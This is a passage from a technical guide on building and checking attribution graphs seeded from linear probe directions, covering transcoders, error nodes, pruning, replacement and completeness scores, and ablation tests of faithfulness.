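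N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They then weight each logit by its probability, rank the nodes by their influence on the logits, and keep the top nodes up to 80% of the total. A second round keeps edges up to 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500. They chose these thresholds by hand, to make the graphs readable without losing important paths.

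For a probe, the probe node gets a weight of 1 and every logit gets 0. In the example, if A, B and the error node were the only nodes, their influence would equal their shares of the score. A accounts for 77%, and adding the error node would bring the total to 93%, so a strict 80% limit keeps only A. The pruned graph would be easy to read but would omit 23% of the score, and it would not show that most of the omitted part came from the error node. The probe node's incoming edges are therefore worth reading before pruning.

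Because influence is computed from absolute values, pruning keeps features that cancel each other. If one feature adds 5 to the score and another subtracts 5, both keep their full influence, although together they contribute nothing. This is useful for probes because logistic-regression weights often cancel noise in this way. However, influence doesn't measure a node's net contribution to the score, so the researcher should check the signed edges when interpreting the graph.

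Some evidence supports ranking features by influence. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence predicted the change better than its direct edge to the logit, which did better than its activation. They tested next-token predictions, so the result might not hold for probe scores, where direct edges may matter more because the path to the target is shorter.

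### Three possible seeds

The decompositions in the earlier sections give two alternatives to seeding with θ. One is to seed with the approximation θ̂. The formula is the same, but the edges add up to θ̂ᵀx instead of the full score. This graph covers only the chosen features and leaves out the contribution of the remainder r.

The other alternative is to start the graph from the features of an SAE at the probe's layer. Only features active on this prompt are included, each with weight θᵀdᵢ, so together they give the score of the SAE's reconstruction. This connects the graph to the score decomposition, but it changes the direction that the graph traces.

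To see why, let the rows of W_enc be the SAE's encoder vectors and the columns of W_dec its decoder vectors. Let M be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for each inactive one. For the usual activation functions, the feature activations on this prompt are

a = M(W_enc x + b_enc)

The SAE's reconstruction is x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec, and its score is

θᵀx̂ = θᵀW_dec M W_enc x + constant

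If M stays fixed, the vector that multiplies x is therefore

W_encᵀ M W_decᵀ θ = Σ (θᵀdᵢ) eᵢ, summed over the active features

The graph traces this vector instead of θ. The vector is a sum of encoder vectors because the goal is now to find what activated the SAE features that write along θ, rather than what wrote along θ. It also varies between prompts because M does.

The difference matters even in the small example. Section 3 used an SAE whose encoder vectors equal its decoder vectors, with no offsets and a threshold of 1. All three features fire on x, and the traced direction is

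0.6 d₁ − 0.024 d₂ + 0 d₃ = (0.5856, −0.0192, 0, 0)

The edges from A, B and the error node are now 2.928, 0.672 and 0. B's edge is about two and a half times what it was, because the new direction has almost no weight on the second dimension, where θ reduces B's edge. The seed looks better than it is because the edges add up to 3.6, which is closer to the true score of 3.912 than the 2.952 from the signed approximation θ̂.

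This encoder is cruder than a trained one, and its reconstruction of x, (9.2, 4, 1, 0), is poor. If the encoder recovered the best coefficients exactly, the third seed would be (0.6, −0.48, 0, 0), which equals θ̂. A trained encoder generally won't match either case, so the researcher should compute the cosine between the traced vector and θ before interpreting the graph.

| Seed | Needs | Score it explains | What it loses |
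|---|---|---|---|
| θ | Only the probe | θᵀx | None of the score, but it doesn't say which concepts make up θ |
| θ̂ | A sparse fit of θ | θ̂ᵀx | The contribution of the remainder r |
| Active SAE features, weighted by θᵀdᵢ | An SAE at the probe's layer | θᵀx̂ | The SAE's error on this prompt, and any effect of features switching on or off |

Seeding with θ is the best default. It keeps the whole score and doesn't depend on how well anyone chose k or λ.

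The third seed is useful when the graph should show how named SAE features arise. It's then better to give each active SAE feature its own node, with an edge of aᵢθᵀdᵢ to the probe, than to merge the features into one vector. With two more nodes, one for the offset and one for θᵀε, the score of the SAE's error, the contributions sum to θᵀx. The graph would show the size of the error node but wouldn't trace it back any further.

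### Tracing with SAEs instead of transcoders

A graph can also use SAE features as nodes throughout, with the model's original MLPs between them. The seed is still θᵀx, but the edges are harder to compute because an effect that passes through an MLP is nonlinear.

Hanna and colleagues describe two ways of handling this. The direct way is to set each active feature to zero and measure what changes, but this requires a separate forward pass for every feature, which takes a lot of compute even in small models. The other is to multiply a feature's activation by the gradient of the target, as in a method by Neel Nanda that Samuel Marks and colleagues later extended. According to Hanna and colleagues, gradient methods are faster but give lower-quality estimates.

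Multiplying a feature's activation by the gradient can misestimate the feature's effect. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, a − 3), where a is the activation of its only input feature, and a is 5 on this prompt. Removing the feature reduces the output from 2 to 0, so its actual effect is 2. But the gradient at a = 5 is 1, so multiplying it by the activation gives an effect of 5.

Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient over a range of activations. They start from a baseline a₀, often zero, and move to the actual value a in a straight line:

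effect = (a − a₀) × average gradient between a₀ and a

The neuron's gradient is 0 below 3 and 1 above it. Its average between 0 and 5 is therefore 0.4, and the estimated effect is 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is correct. The method needs the gradient at several points along the line, so it takes more compute than a single backward pass. When many features feed the same neuron, the estimate also depends on the baseline and on whether the features change together or one at a time.

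A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to build graphs for individual prompts, stopping gradients at the nonlinear parts, and separately studied connections that hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs follow essentially the same logic. They extended the approach to CLTs, added error nodes, and introduced pruning that considers the whole graph.

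Transcoder edges are exact, but only for a version of the model in which transcoder features and error vectors replace the MLPs. The edges in an SAE graph are approximate, but they pass through the model's own MLPs. If a transcoder produces the right MLP output from the wrong features, the graph will show the wrong mechanism even though its edges are exact. For most probes the transcoder graph is still more practical, because it needs only one backward pass per target and doesn't require a baseline.

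### Available tools

Most open work uses the circuit-tracer library. Hanna and colleagues' 2025 paper on the library describes targets that are logits or functions of logits, such as the difference between two words' logits. These targets don't cover most probes, because a probe's score at layer 14 is generally not a function of the logits.

Version 0.5.0, a more recent release, adds custom targets. Its package page, which credits Hanna and colleagues, lists a CustomTarget option and a demonstration that covers "specific logits or directions". However, this release came from a fork (a separate copy of the code) under the account Caerii, not from the project's official repository, so the official version may not support custom targets in the same way.

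Anyone tracing from a probe direction should check where the software places it. A logit depends on the final residual stream at the last token, so code written for logits may put θ there by default. Tracing an intermediate probe means changing the layer and token position as well as the vector. Palit and colleagues have released code for probe seeds, which uses CLTs from circuit-tracer.

The package page lists transcoders for these models:

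| Model | Per-layer transcoders | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Yes | Two, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3 (0.6B to 14B) | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | No | Yes |

Gemma 3 needs a second backend, NNSight, which is slower, uses more memory and is still experimental. A direction in a model without transcoders can't be traced this way until someone trains them, so the choice of model may matter more than the choice of probe. Draye and colleagues report training a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Their library passes the trained CLT to circuit-tracer, which computes the graphs.

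Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. A free Google Colab GPU is enough for the 2B model. Transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library saves memory by leaving their decoders on disk until they are needed.

By default, the command line in version 0.5.0 computes inputs for at most 7,500 feature nodes, then keeps the nodes that account for 80% of node influence and the edges that account for 98% of edge influence. At 88 active features per token, a prompt of 86 tokens would exceed the 7,500-node limit. Palit and colleagues kept their examples to 60 tokens or fewer to make the graphs easier to interpret.

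Users can produce graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3 4B on the Neuronpedia website without writing code. The site's newsletter, Neuronpedia (2026), announces a separate tool from the OpenMOSS group that traces attention patterns, which circuit-tracer freezes.

### Common mistakes

The simplest check on a finished graph is to add up the seed's incoming edges before pruning and compare the total with θᵀx from an ordinary run of the model. Apart from constant offsets, the two should agree to within rounding error. A mismatch usually means the seed is in the wrong place or some nodes are missing. But agreement doesn't show that θ is the right vector, because the two values should match for any vector.

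The easiest mistake to make is probably choosing the wrong hook point, the place in a layer where software records or changes activations. A layer has hook points before the attention block, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. If a researcher trains a probe on the output of block 14 but places the seed at the input to that block's MLP, the graph will leave out everything the MLP contributes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the Qwen-3 transcoders read the MLP input after normalisation. Placing a residual-stream probe there would send θ back through the normalisation step and trace a different direction. The comparison with θᵀx can catch these errors only if x comes from the hook point where the probe was trained.

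Failing to convert a probe from standardised to raw activations changes both the direction and the length of θ. A change in length alone doesn't affect the shares or the pruning within one graph, but it does affect comparisons of edges between two probes, so the probes should have the same length or scores in the same units.

The score can also include constant offsets, since transcoder decoders often add a fixed vector at each layer and a probe may have its own intercept. If these offsets contribute 2 to a score of 5, the edges add up to only 3. Dividing by the sum of the edges would then exaggerate every feature's share of the score, so it's clearer to divide by the full score and list the offset separately.

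Passing θ through the code for tracing logits can introduce another error. Before tracing a logit, circuit-tracer subtracts the average of the vocabulary's output vectors, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This reason doesn't apply to a probe, which has no vocabulary, and the subtraction would make the graph trace θ minus that average.

Pruning the graph by influence on the logits is the most damaging mistake, because the result still looks sensible. In the procedure of Ameisen and colleagues, only logits have weight. A probe added as an extra node has zero weight, so pruning can remove the features that matter only to the probe. For the toxic quotation, the features that detect the insult could disappear while those that predict "removed" stay. A limit on the number of nodes can exclude the same features before pruning if the software chooses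 nodes by their influence on the logits.

Palit and colleagues describe keeping the features that explain 80% of the effect on "the final logit" and the edges that explain 95%. They may have kept the standard wording but meant the probe score. Anyone repeating their method should give the probe all the weight, both when choosing which features to trace and when pruning.

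## Reading the error nodes

In the running example, the error node supplies 16% of the probe score, and the uncovered remainder r makes up 41% of θ. A dictionary missed both, but they have different causes, and a researcher would fix them in different ways.

### Error nodes and the uncovered remainder

The uncovered remainder r depends only on θ and the chosen features, so it is the same for every prompt, whereas an error node belongs to one MLP at one token position on one prompt. The remainder and the error nodes also often come from different dictionaries, because researchers usually decompose θ with an SAE and build the graph with transcoders.

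The two gaps can overlap. On the example activation x = (6.2, 1.6, 1, 1.5), the remainder contributes 0.96 to the score: 0.64 from the error node and 0.32 from feature B, which also writes to the fourth dimension. So a transcoder feature can write along a part of θ that the SAE features don't cover.

Even without transcoder errors, r can be large. Suppose the transcoder reconstructed every MLP perfectly and feature B wrote the full 1.5 to the fourth dimension. The error node would vanish, but r would still make up 41% of θ and contribute 0.96 to the score. The error node can also be large when r is zero. Suppose θ were exactly d₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), so that r was zero, but the transcoder had never learned feature A. A's output would then fall into the error node, which would supply 5 of the total score of 6.2, or 81%.

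A large remainder makes θ hard to describe in words but doesn't hinder tracing when the seed is θ itself. Large error nodes block tracing even if θ matches a single well-understood feature.

### Exact sums that explain nothing

Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses only the transcoders' reconstructions, from a local replacement model, which adds the errors back. Attribution graphs describe the local model, so their edges add up to the probe score.

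The contributions in the graph would add up just as well with a useless transcoder. If none of its features ever fired, each error node would hold an entire MLP output, apart from any constant offset. The graph would then show how much of the score came from each MLP at each position, which can be computed from the residual stream without any dictionary.

The trace stops at error nodes only because the method treats each error as a constant. The original MLP computes this missing part of its output from its input, as it does the rest, so changing an earlier word would usually change the error too.

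### The error share of a probe score

The direct share is easy to compute, because the first backward pass from θ already gives an edge for every error node:

direct error share = Σ A(e→θ) / θᵀx

The sum runs over all error nodes e, and gives 16% in the example.

Errors also affect the score indirectly, through features. Suppose 40% of the input that activates feature A comes from error nodes in earlier layers, and none of feature B's does. A's edge to θ is 3.0, so those earlier errors contribute another 1.2. Errors then contribute 1.84 in total, or 47% of the score, and a researcher who looked only at the direct edges would miss more than half of that contribution.

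One more backward pass gives this total. This time the gradient should pass through the active features, while the attention patterns, normalisation factors and error vectors stay fixed. The usual activation functions either set a feature to zero or pass its input through unchanged, so with a fixed set of active features the score is linear in the error vectors. If gₑ is the gradient at error vector e,

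total error share = Σ eᵀgₑ / θᵀx

Both shares are signed, so large contributions from different error nodes can cancel even though all of them are unexplained. A measure based on absolute values is also needed.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two such measures, both based on the influence matrix from the pruning step. The measures are easiest to understand by imagining a random walk backwards from the output. At each node, the walk follows one incoming edge, chosen with probability proportional to its absolute size. It stops when it reaches a token embedding or an error node.

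The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at an embedding. The completeness score is the average fraction of a node's input that comes from features and embeddings, with each node weighted by its influence on the output:

completeness = Σ wₜ(1 − fₜ) / Σ wₜ

Here fₜ is the fraction of node t's absolute input that comes from errors, and wₜ is the probability that the walk passes through t. Ameisen and colleagues say completeness gives "partial credit", because a path that runs through three features before reaching an error still adds to the completeness score, though it adds nothing to the replacement score.

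For a probe, both the walk and the pruning have to start at θ rather than at the logits. If all the inputs in the example are positive, the replacement score is 53% and the completeness score is 74%.

The two scores are linked by the average number of steps in the walk, L:

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / L

Longer paths have more chances to reach an error node, so they lower the replacement score even if each step is equally well explained. A probe seed at layer 8 has fewer MLPs before it than a logit seed does, so it may get a higher replacement score even if the dictionary represents the concept no better. A fairer comparison is with another direction at the same layer and token, such as one from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

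### Published values

All of the following scores are for graphs that start from logits.

| Model | Dictionary | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer research model | CLT, 10 million features | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Anthropic's 18-layer research model | Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLTs from CLT-Forge | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |

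The first two rows come from Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ widely, probably because paths through per-layer transcoders are longer. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from an embedding to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

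The third row is from Draye and colleagues. It doesn't show that their CLTs are better than Anthropic's, because the models and prompts differ.

Pruning lowers the scores further, since Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left at the default threshold, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. A paper that shows a pruned graph should therefore give the scores for both the pruned and full graphs.

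Averages can also hide prompts on which tracing fails. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features came from. This is a bad sign for probes that detect harmful requests, because disguised requests are the ones a researcher would most like to explain. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint report from five organisations, says that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

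### What the errors contain

If the errors were random noise, a large error node might not matter much. Most of the evidence on whether they are random comes from SAEs on the residual stream, so it may not fully apply to transcoders.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. As a control, he moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. He called the errors pathological because they seemed to damage specifically what the model relied on.

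A random vector was too weak a control because it lies mostly in directions that the model hardly uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the experiment using the difference between two other activations, scaled to the same length, as the control. At layer 6, SAE errors had nearly the same effect as this control, though the gap varied a good deal between layers.

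SAE errors affect the model about as much as an ordinary difference of the same size between two activations, so they don't seem unusually harmful, but they aren't harmless noise either. We would expect an effect of this size if the errors contained real information that the dictionary missed.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regressions to predict an SAE's error from the activation it was reconstructing. They tested open SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The regressions explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, but less of the error vector itself, between 15% and 72% depending on the SAE.

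In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different sizes, as long as the number of active features was similar. The predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew. Engels and colleagues think the predictable part includes features that a larger SAE would learn, while much of the unpredictable part may not be a sparse sum of features. If they are right, a larger dictionary can remove only some of the error.

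Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly. If a small dictionary reconstructs a prompt badly, a larger one of the same kind will probably do relatively badly on it too.

Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a better algorithm for choosing the features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so most of the error doesn't come from the encoder.

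The predictable part could in principle be traced further. If a matrix M predicts the SAE error from the activation, then ε ≈ Mx, and the missing score is

θᵀε ≈ θᵀMx = (Mᵀθ)ᵀx

This is another probe score, with direction Mᵀθ. Doing the same at an MLP would give part of an error node an incoming edge. But M comes from a regression, so it describes what correlates with the error, not necessarily how the MLP computes it.

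A skip transcoder builds this idea into the dictionary by adding a linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. Lindsey and colleagues found that on GPT-2 this connection reduced the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders but didn't improve their replacement scores. They suspect that it also passes on errors from earlier layers. On a small Llama model, the connection seemed to help somewhat, though less than a CLT did.

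They also trained transcoders further to make the full replacement model's predictions match the original's. To their surprise again, this improved the predictions but not the replacement scores. Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. For now, people still train transcoders on reconstruction error and hope that reducing it will produce better graphs.

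### Reducing the errors

Adding up the error influence by layer and by token position before training anything can show where it is concentrated. If one layer accounts for most of it, the whole dictionary doesn't need to be replaced. The first token needs a separate check because GPT-2 gives it an activation with an unusually large norm. This distorted Lindsey and colleagues' scores until they put an end-of-text marker in front of each prompt and left the marker out of the attribution.

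Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features to the dictionary improved both scores, with diminishing returns, but that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped more. Another option is a denser dictionary, in which more features fire at once. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess. Both options require more computation, and a larger dictionary also increases feature splitting.

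**Training further on data about the concept** suits errors that come from unusual text, such as jailbreaks or slurs. It needs much less data than training from scratch, but the gains may be modest, as they were when the DeepMind team trained its SAE further on chat data. It can also change what existing features respond to, so their labels need checking again. The training data should exclude the prompts the researcher plans to trace, since a low error on those would otherwise mean little.

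**Fitting extra features to the errors** keeps the old features and their labels. Engels and colleagues split the errors of one Gemma 2 9B SAE into predictable and unpredictable parts and trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs explained about 46% and 41% of the variance, respectively, and the features from the predictable part were slightly easier to interpret. For a transcoder, the extra features would have to read the MLP's input and predict the error in its output. Training them only on the part of the error that affects θ could easily produce a single feature that acts as a second probe, which would reduce the error share without bringing the researcher closer to an explanation.

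An MLP's output is an exact weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, plus a constant. Replacing the transcoder features at one layer with the original neurons therefore removes that layer's error node and gives every neuron an exact edge to θ. With a CLT, the researcher also has to remove what features from earlier layers write to that layer's output, or the graph will include those contributions twice.

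The drawback of using neurons is that many more of them are active than features, and the edges into them are only estimates, as in an SAE graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons above an activation threshold did much worse than either kind of transcoder on interpretability and reconstruction, though they still expect neuron graphs to be useful. Using neurons only at the one or two layers with the largest errors seems like a reasonable compromise.

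None of these remedies helps with the frozen attention patterns. The OpenMOSS tool on Neuronpedia uses learned features for attention, but these are also approximations and can have errors.

### Reporting a graph with large errors

A report should name the dictionary and give the direct and total error shares, along with both scores computed with θ as the seed. It should also identify the layers and positions that contain most of the error.

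Even the direct edges from features can be inaccurate. Suppose the transcoder made feature A twice as active as it should be. A's edge to θ would be 6.0, and the error node would correct for this with an edge of −2.36. The total score would still be 3.912, but A would appear to supply 153% of it. A large error edge with the opposite sign, at the same layer and position as an important feature, is a warning that the feature's edge is too big.

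A small error edge can also be misleading. The example's 0.64 could be the sum of contributions of 5 and −4.36 from two missing features. Feature A is the largest contributor in this dictionary, but it may not be the largest in the model.

| Claim | If errors carry a large share |
|---|---|
| This feature writes along θ on this prompt | Still supported, if no nearby error cancels it |
| This path contributes to the score | A reasonable hypothesis to test by intervening |
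| This feature is the main source of the score | Not supported |
| The model doesn't use some other concept | Not supported |
| The score ultimately comes from these words | Supported only for the paths that reach an embedding |

For the toxic quotation, a graph full of errors could still be useful, because every error node has a known layer and position. If most of the score came from error nodes on the words of the insult, the researcher would know which MLPs supplied it, but not what those MLPs were responding to. The graph could not rule out that they were responding to the earlier mention of a harassment complaint as well as to the insult, because attention can carry information forward from earlier tokens.

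## Testing whether the graph explains the direction

An attribution graph can fail to explain θ because it was seeded with the approximation θ̂, which omits the residual r, or because its features reproduce the model's MLP outputs through a different computation than the model uses. Tracing θ̂ and r separately on the same prompt shows how much the choice of seed matters. A different computation is harder to detect, because the researcher has to intervene in the original model and check whether the probe score changes as the graph predicts.

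### Splitting each edge between θ̂ and r

With the attention patterns and normalisation factors frozen, nothing to the left of θ in the edge formula, aₛ Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) θ, depends on the seed. Since θ = θ̂ + r, the edge from any feature s splits in two:

A(s→θ) = A(s→θ̂) + A(s→r)

The edges from token embeddings and error nodes split in the same way. In the running example, θ̂ = (0.6, −0.48, 0, 0) and r = (0, 0, 0, 0.64), which gives these edges:

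| Node | Edge to θ | Edge to θ̂ | Edge to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Feature B | 0.272 | −0.048 | 0.32 |
| Error node | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Total | 3.912 | 2.952 | 0.96 |

Feature A's contribution is the same whether the seed is θ or θ̂. Feature B's contribution is positive for θ but slightly negative for θ̂, because most of B's positive effect comes through the fourth dimension, which θ̂ lacks. Someone who traced only θ̂ would therefore wrongly conclude that whatever B detects slightly lowers the score.

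The θ̂ graph no longer has an error node with a direct edge to the seed. This makes the graph look more complete, but only because the seed now excludes the part of the score that the transcoder failed to explain. Errors can still reach θ̂ through features. If earlier error nodes supply 40% of A's input, as in the previous section, they contribute 1.2 to the θ̂ score, or 41% of it.

The split holds for any θ̂, even a very bad one, so checking that the edges add up only tests the software. They won't add up if someone has rescaled θ̂ to length one or placed the seeds at different layers or positions. Edges between earlier nodes don't depend on the seed, so the three unpruned graphs differ only in the edges into the seed. One backward pass from θ̂ gives the edges to θ̂, and subtraction gives the edges to r.

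The researcher should compare the edges to r node by node, because large differences can cancel in the totals. The non-negative approximation 0.6 d₁ comes within 5% of the full score, but it gives B an edge of 0.72, more than two and a half times B's edge to θ, and again gives the error node an edge of zero. The edges to r are −0.448 for B and 0.64 for the error node, so they mostly cancel.

If all the edges to r are small, the features in θ̂ fairly describe what the graph traces on this prompt, even if the geometric covered share is low. If several edges are large and come from transcoder features, the SAE features chosen for θ̂ leave out something that the transcoder can express, so adding more of them might help. Large edges from error nodes suggest that neither dictionary has features for that part of the score.

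### Why pruned graphs don't add up

Pruning ranks nodes by absolute influence, and a node's absolute influences on θ̂ and r don't necessarily sum to its absolute influence on θ. For example, the absolute values of B's edges to θ̂ and r sum to 0.368, but its edge to θ is 0.272. Each graph also has its own total, so the same edge can be a large share of one graph's total and a small share of another's.

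Suppose A, B and the error node are the only nodes, and the pruning rule adds nodes in order of influence until they account for at least 80% of the total. For θ, A has 77% of the influence, so the rule keeps A and the error node. For θ̂, A has 98%, so the rule keeps A alone. For r, it keeps the error node and B. Adding the pruned graphs for θ̂ and r would give B an edge of 0.32, although B is absent from the pruned graph for θ. (The stricter rule in the earlier section on pruning, which never goes past 80%, would leave the θ̂ graph with no nodes at all.)

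A reader who saw only the pruned θ̂ graph would think that one interpretable feature explained the whole concept, so the comparison should use unpruned edges. For a readable figure, the researcher can take every node that remains after pruning in any of the three graphs and show its signed edges to all three seeds.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

Seeding with θ avoids approximating the probe direction, but the graph is still an approximation because its nodes are dictionary features. Palit and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own probe-seeded graphs, since a concept that the cross-layer transcoder omits or merges with another cannot appear as its own node. A graph is mechanistically faithful if it describes the steps the model actually takes. Even with zero reconstruction error, the graph may not be faithful in this sense, because the transcoder may compute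 the MLP's output in a different way from the MLP.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example of a transcoder that is unfaithful to the computation it replaces. The original computation takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector, using one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned nearly the same solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of a single vector, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fired on this vector and produced the whole output at once.

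The output was correct, but the original computation doesn't treat that vector specially. The transcoder used one active feature instead of three because training rewarded sparsity. This matters when the input changes, because each output in the original depends only on its own input, while near the repeated vector each of the transcoder's three outputs depends on all three inputs. Real training text also contains a lot of repetition, such as legal boilerplate, so the same could plausibly happen with standard wording in harassment reports.

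Olah calls the note very preliminary. He largely fixed the toy transcoder by penalizing differences between its Jacobian and the original's, meaning differences in how their outputs respond to small changes in the input. He doesn't think the two Jacobians should match perfectly in a real model, because neurons that represent several concepts at once blur the Jacobian.

The same idea could be used to test a finished transcoder. The researcher would backpropagate the gradient of θᵀx once through the original MLP and once through the transcoder, then compare the two vectors at the MLP's input. A low cosine similarity would suggest that the MLP and the transcoder respond differently to changes that affect the probe's output.

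Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also skip intermediate steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small Boolean model with known steps to show that a CLT can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step computations with the same result. Suppose features for individual insults activate a contempt feature at a later layer, and only the contempt feature writes along θ. A CLT graph could connect the insult features directly to θ and leave out the contempt feature.

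One way to check a suspiciously short path is to remove only what the early feature writes at its own layer, then let the later MLPs recompute. In the CLT, the later MLPs' contributions depend on the feature's activation, which this edit doesn't change, so those contributions should stay roughly the same. If they fall, the later MLPs were using the early output, and the real computation has at least one more step than the graph shows. A graph built with per-layer transcoders on the same prompt may show which step is missing.

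Graphs can also leave out features whose inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when a question mentions a familiar person. Their graphs contain only active features by default, so they omit any feature that has been fully suppressed. This is a particular problem for explaining low probe scores, since a score may be low because some feature never fired. To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and examined features active on at least one of the two.

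### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness on a larger scale. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph assigned was 0.72, which is fairly good. But influence is unsigned, so they compared only the sizes of the effects, and a graph that gave B's influence the wrong sign could still score well.

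In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the whole internal state of the original 18-layer model with that of its local replacement model, the version that attribution graphs describe. They made the same change to both models and measured how the activations at later layers shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the disagreement grew with each further layer.

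The size of the movement became inaccurate much faster than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the original model's normalisation rescales a perturbed activation, while the replacement model doesn't rescale it. Larger dictionaries didn't help, and the largest were slightly less faithful on some measures. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had broadly similar cosine scores. Attention patterns stayed frozen in both models, so the test doesn't measure disagreement caused by changes in attention.

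For a probe, these results suggest that the predicted effect of a feature one or two layers before θ is more reliable than that of a feature ten layers before it, and that the direction of a predicted change is more reliable than its size.

Experiments with frozen attention are too easy to pass to count as evidence for direct edges. Ameisen and colleagues warn that they are "nearly forced" to confirm them. In the example, switching off A while keeping everything else at its original value changes x from (6.2, 1.6, 1, 1.5) to (1.2, 1.6, 0, 1.5). The score falls from 3.912 to 0.912, which is exactly A's edge of 3.0, and the drop would match the edge with any dictionary. A real test has to let some part of the model recompute between the intervention and the probe. The most informative predictions are about indirect effects, for example, that suppressing a slur feature will lower A's activation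 and therefore the probe score.

### Ablating features in the original model

General tests of whether features are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour apply here, with the probe score as the outcome. To ablate a feature from a per-layer transcoder, the researcher subtracts the feature's activation times its decoder vector from the true MLP output, then runs the later layers. Replacing the whole MLP output with a transcoder reconstruction would also delete the error node, and the score might fall for that reason alone.

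Features from a CLT need more care because they write to several layers. If the researcher subtracts the feature's output at layer 5 and the model recomputes, the MLP at layer 6 may already produce less of the concept. Subtracting the feature's output at layer 6 as well would count the same loss twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, holding them fixed, and letting the rest of the model run. The range must end before the probe's layer, or the test will only repeat the arithmetic. In their case studies, they typically tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. For a probe, it would be better to choose the range beforehand or report the results for every range tried.

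The outcome to measure is θᵀx, as in the ablations of Palit and colleagues, not θ̂ᵀx. The graph predicts that ablating B will lower θᵀx by 0.272, to 3.64, but raise θ̂ᵀx by 0.048, to 3.0. A researcher who used θ̂ both to seed the graph and to score the ablation would find perfect agreement between prediction and result, and draw the wrong conclusion about the probe. Recording both scores is still useful because their difference helps explain a failure.

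| Result of ablating a feature with a large edge to θ̂ | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both scores fall about as much as predicted | The prediction holds, and using θ̂ makes little difference for this feature |
| θ̂ᵀx falls but θᵀx hardly changes | A change along r cancels the effect, so the feature explains only the approximation |
| θᵀx falls much more than θ̂ᵀx | The feature also acts through the part of θ that θ̂ lacks |
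| Both change much less than predicted | Later layers compensate, or the transcoder has the wrong mechanism |
| The result depends on whether attention is frozen | The feature changes where the model attends, which the graph cannot show |

Setting the feature to zero is usually enough, because a probe score is continuous and even a small change in it is measurable. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because smaller changes didn't alter the model's predicted words. Smaller interventions also keep the model closer to the state in which the graph's linear predictions apply.

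### Random features and random directions

A fall in the probe score means little if ablating almost any set of features would cause a similar fall. Birardi and Paulo (2026) show a good way to control for this in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, although they studied next-word predictions. They built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and automatically grouped features with related roles. To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one answer, amplified the features for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

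They compared their groups with random sets with the same number of features at each layer. They also tried the features with the highest influence in the graph, taking enough to match the groups' total influence.

| Prompts | Labelled groups | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
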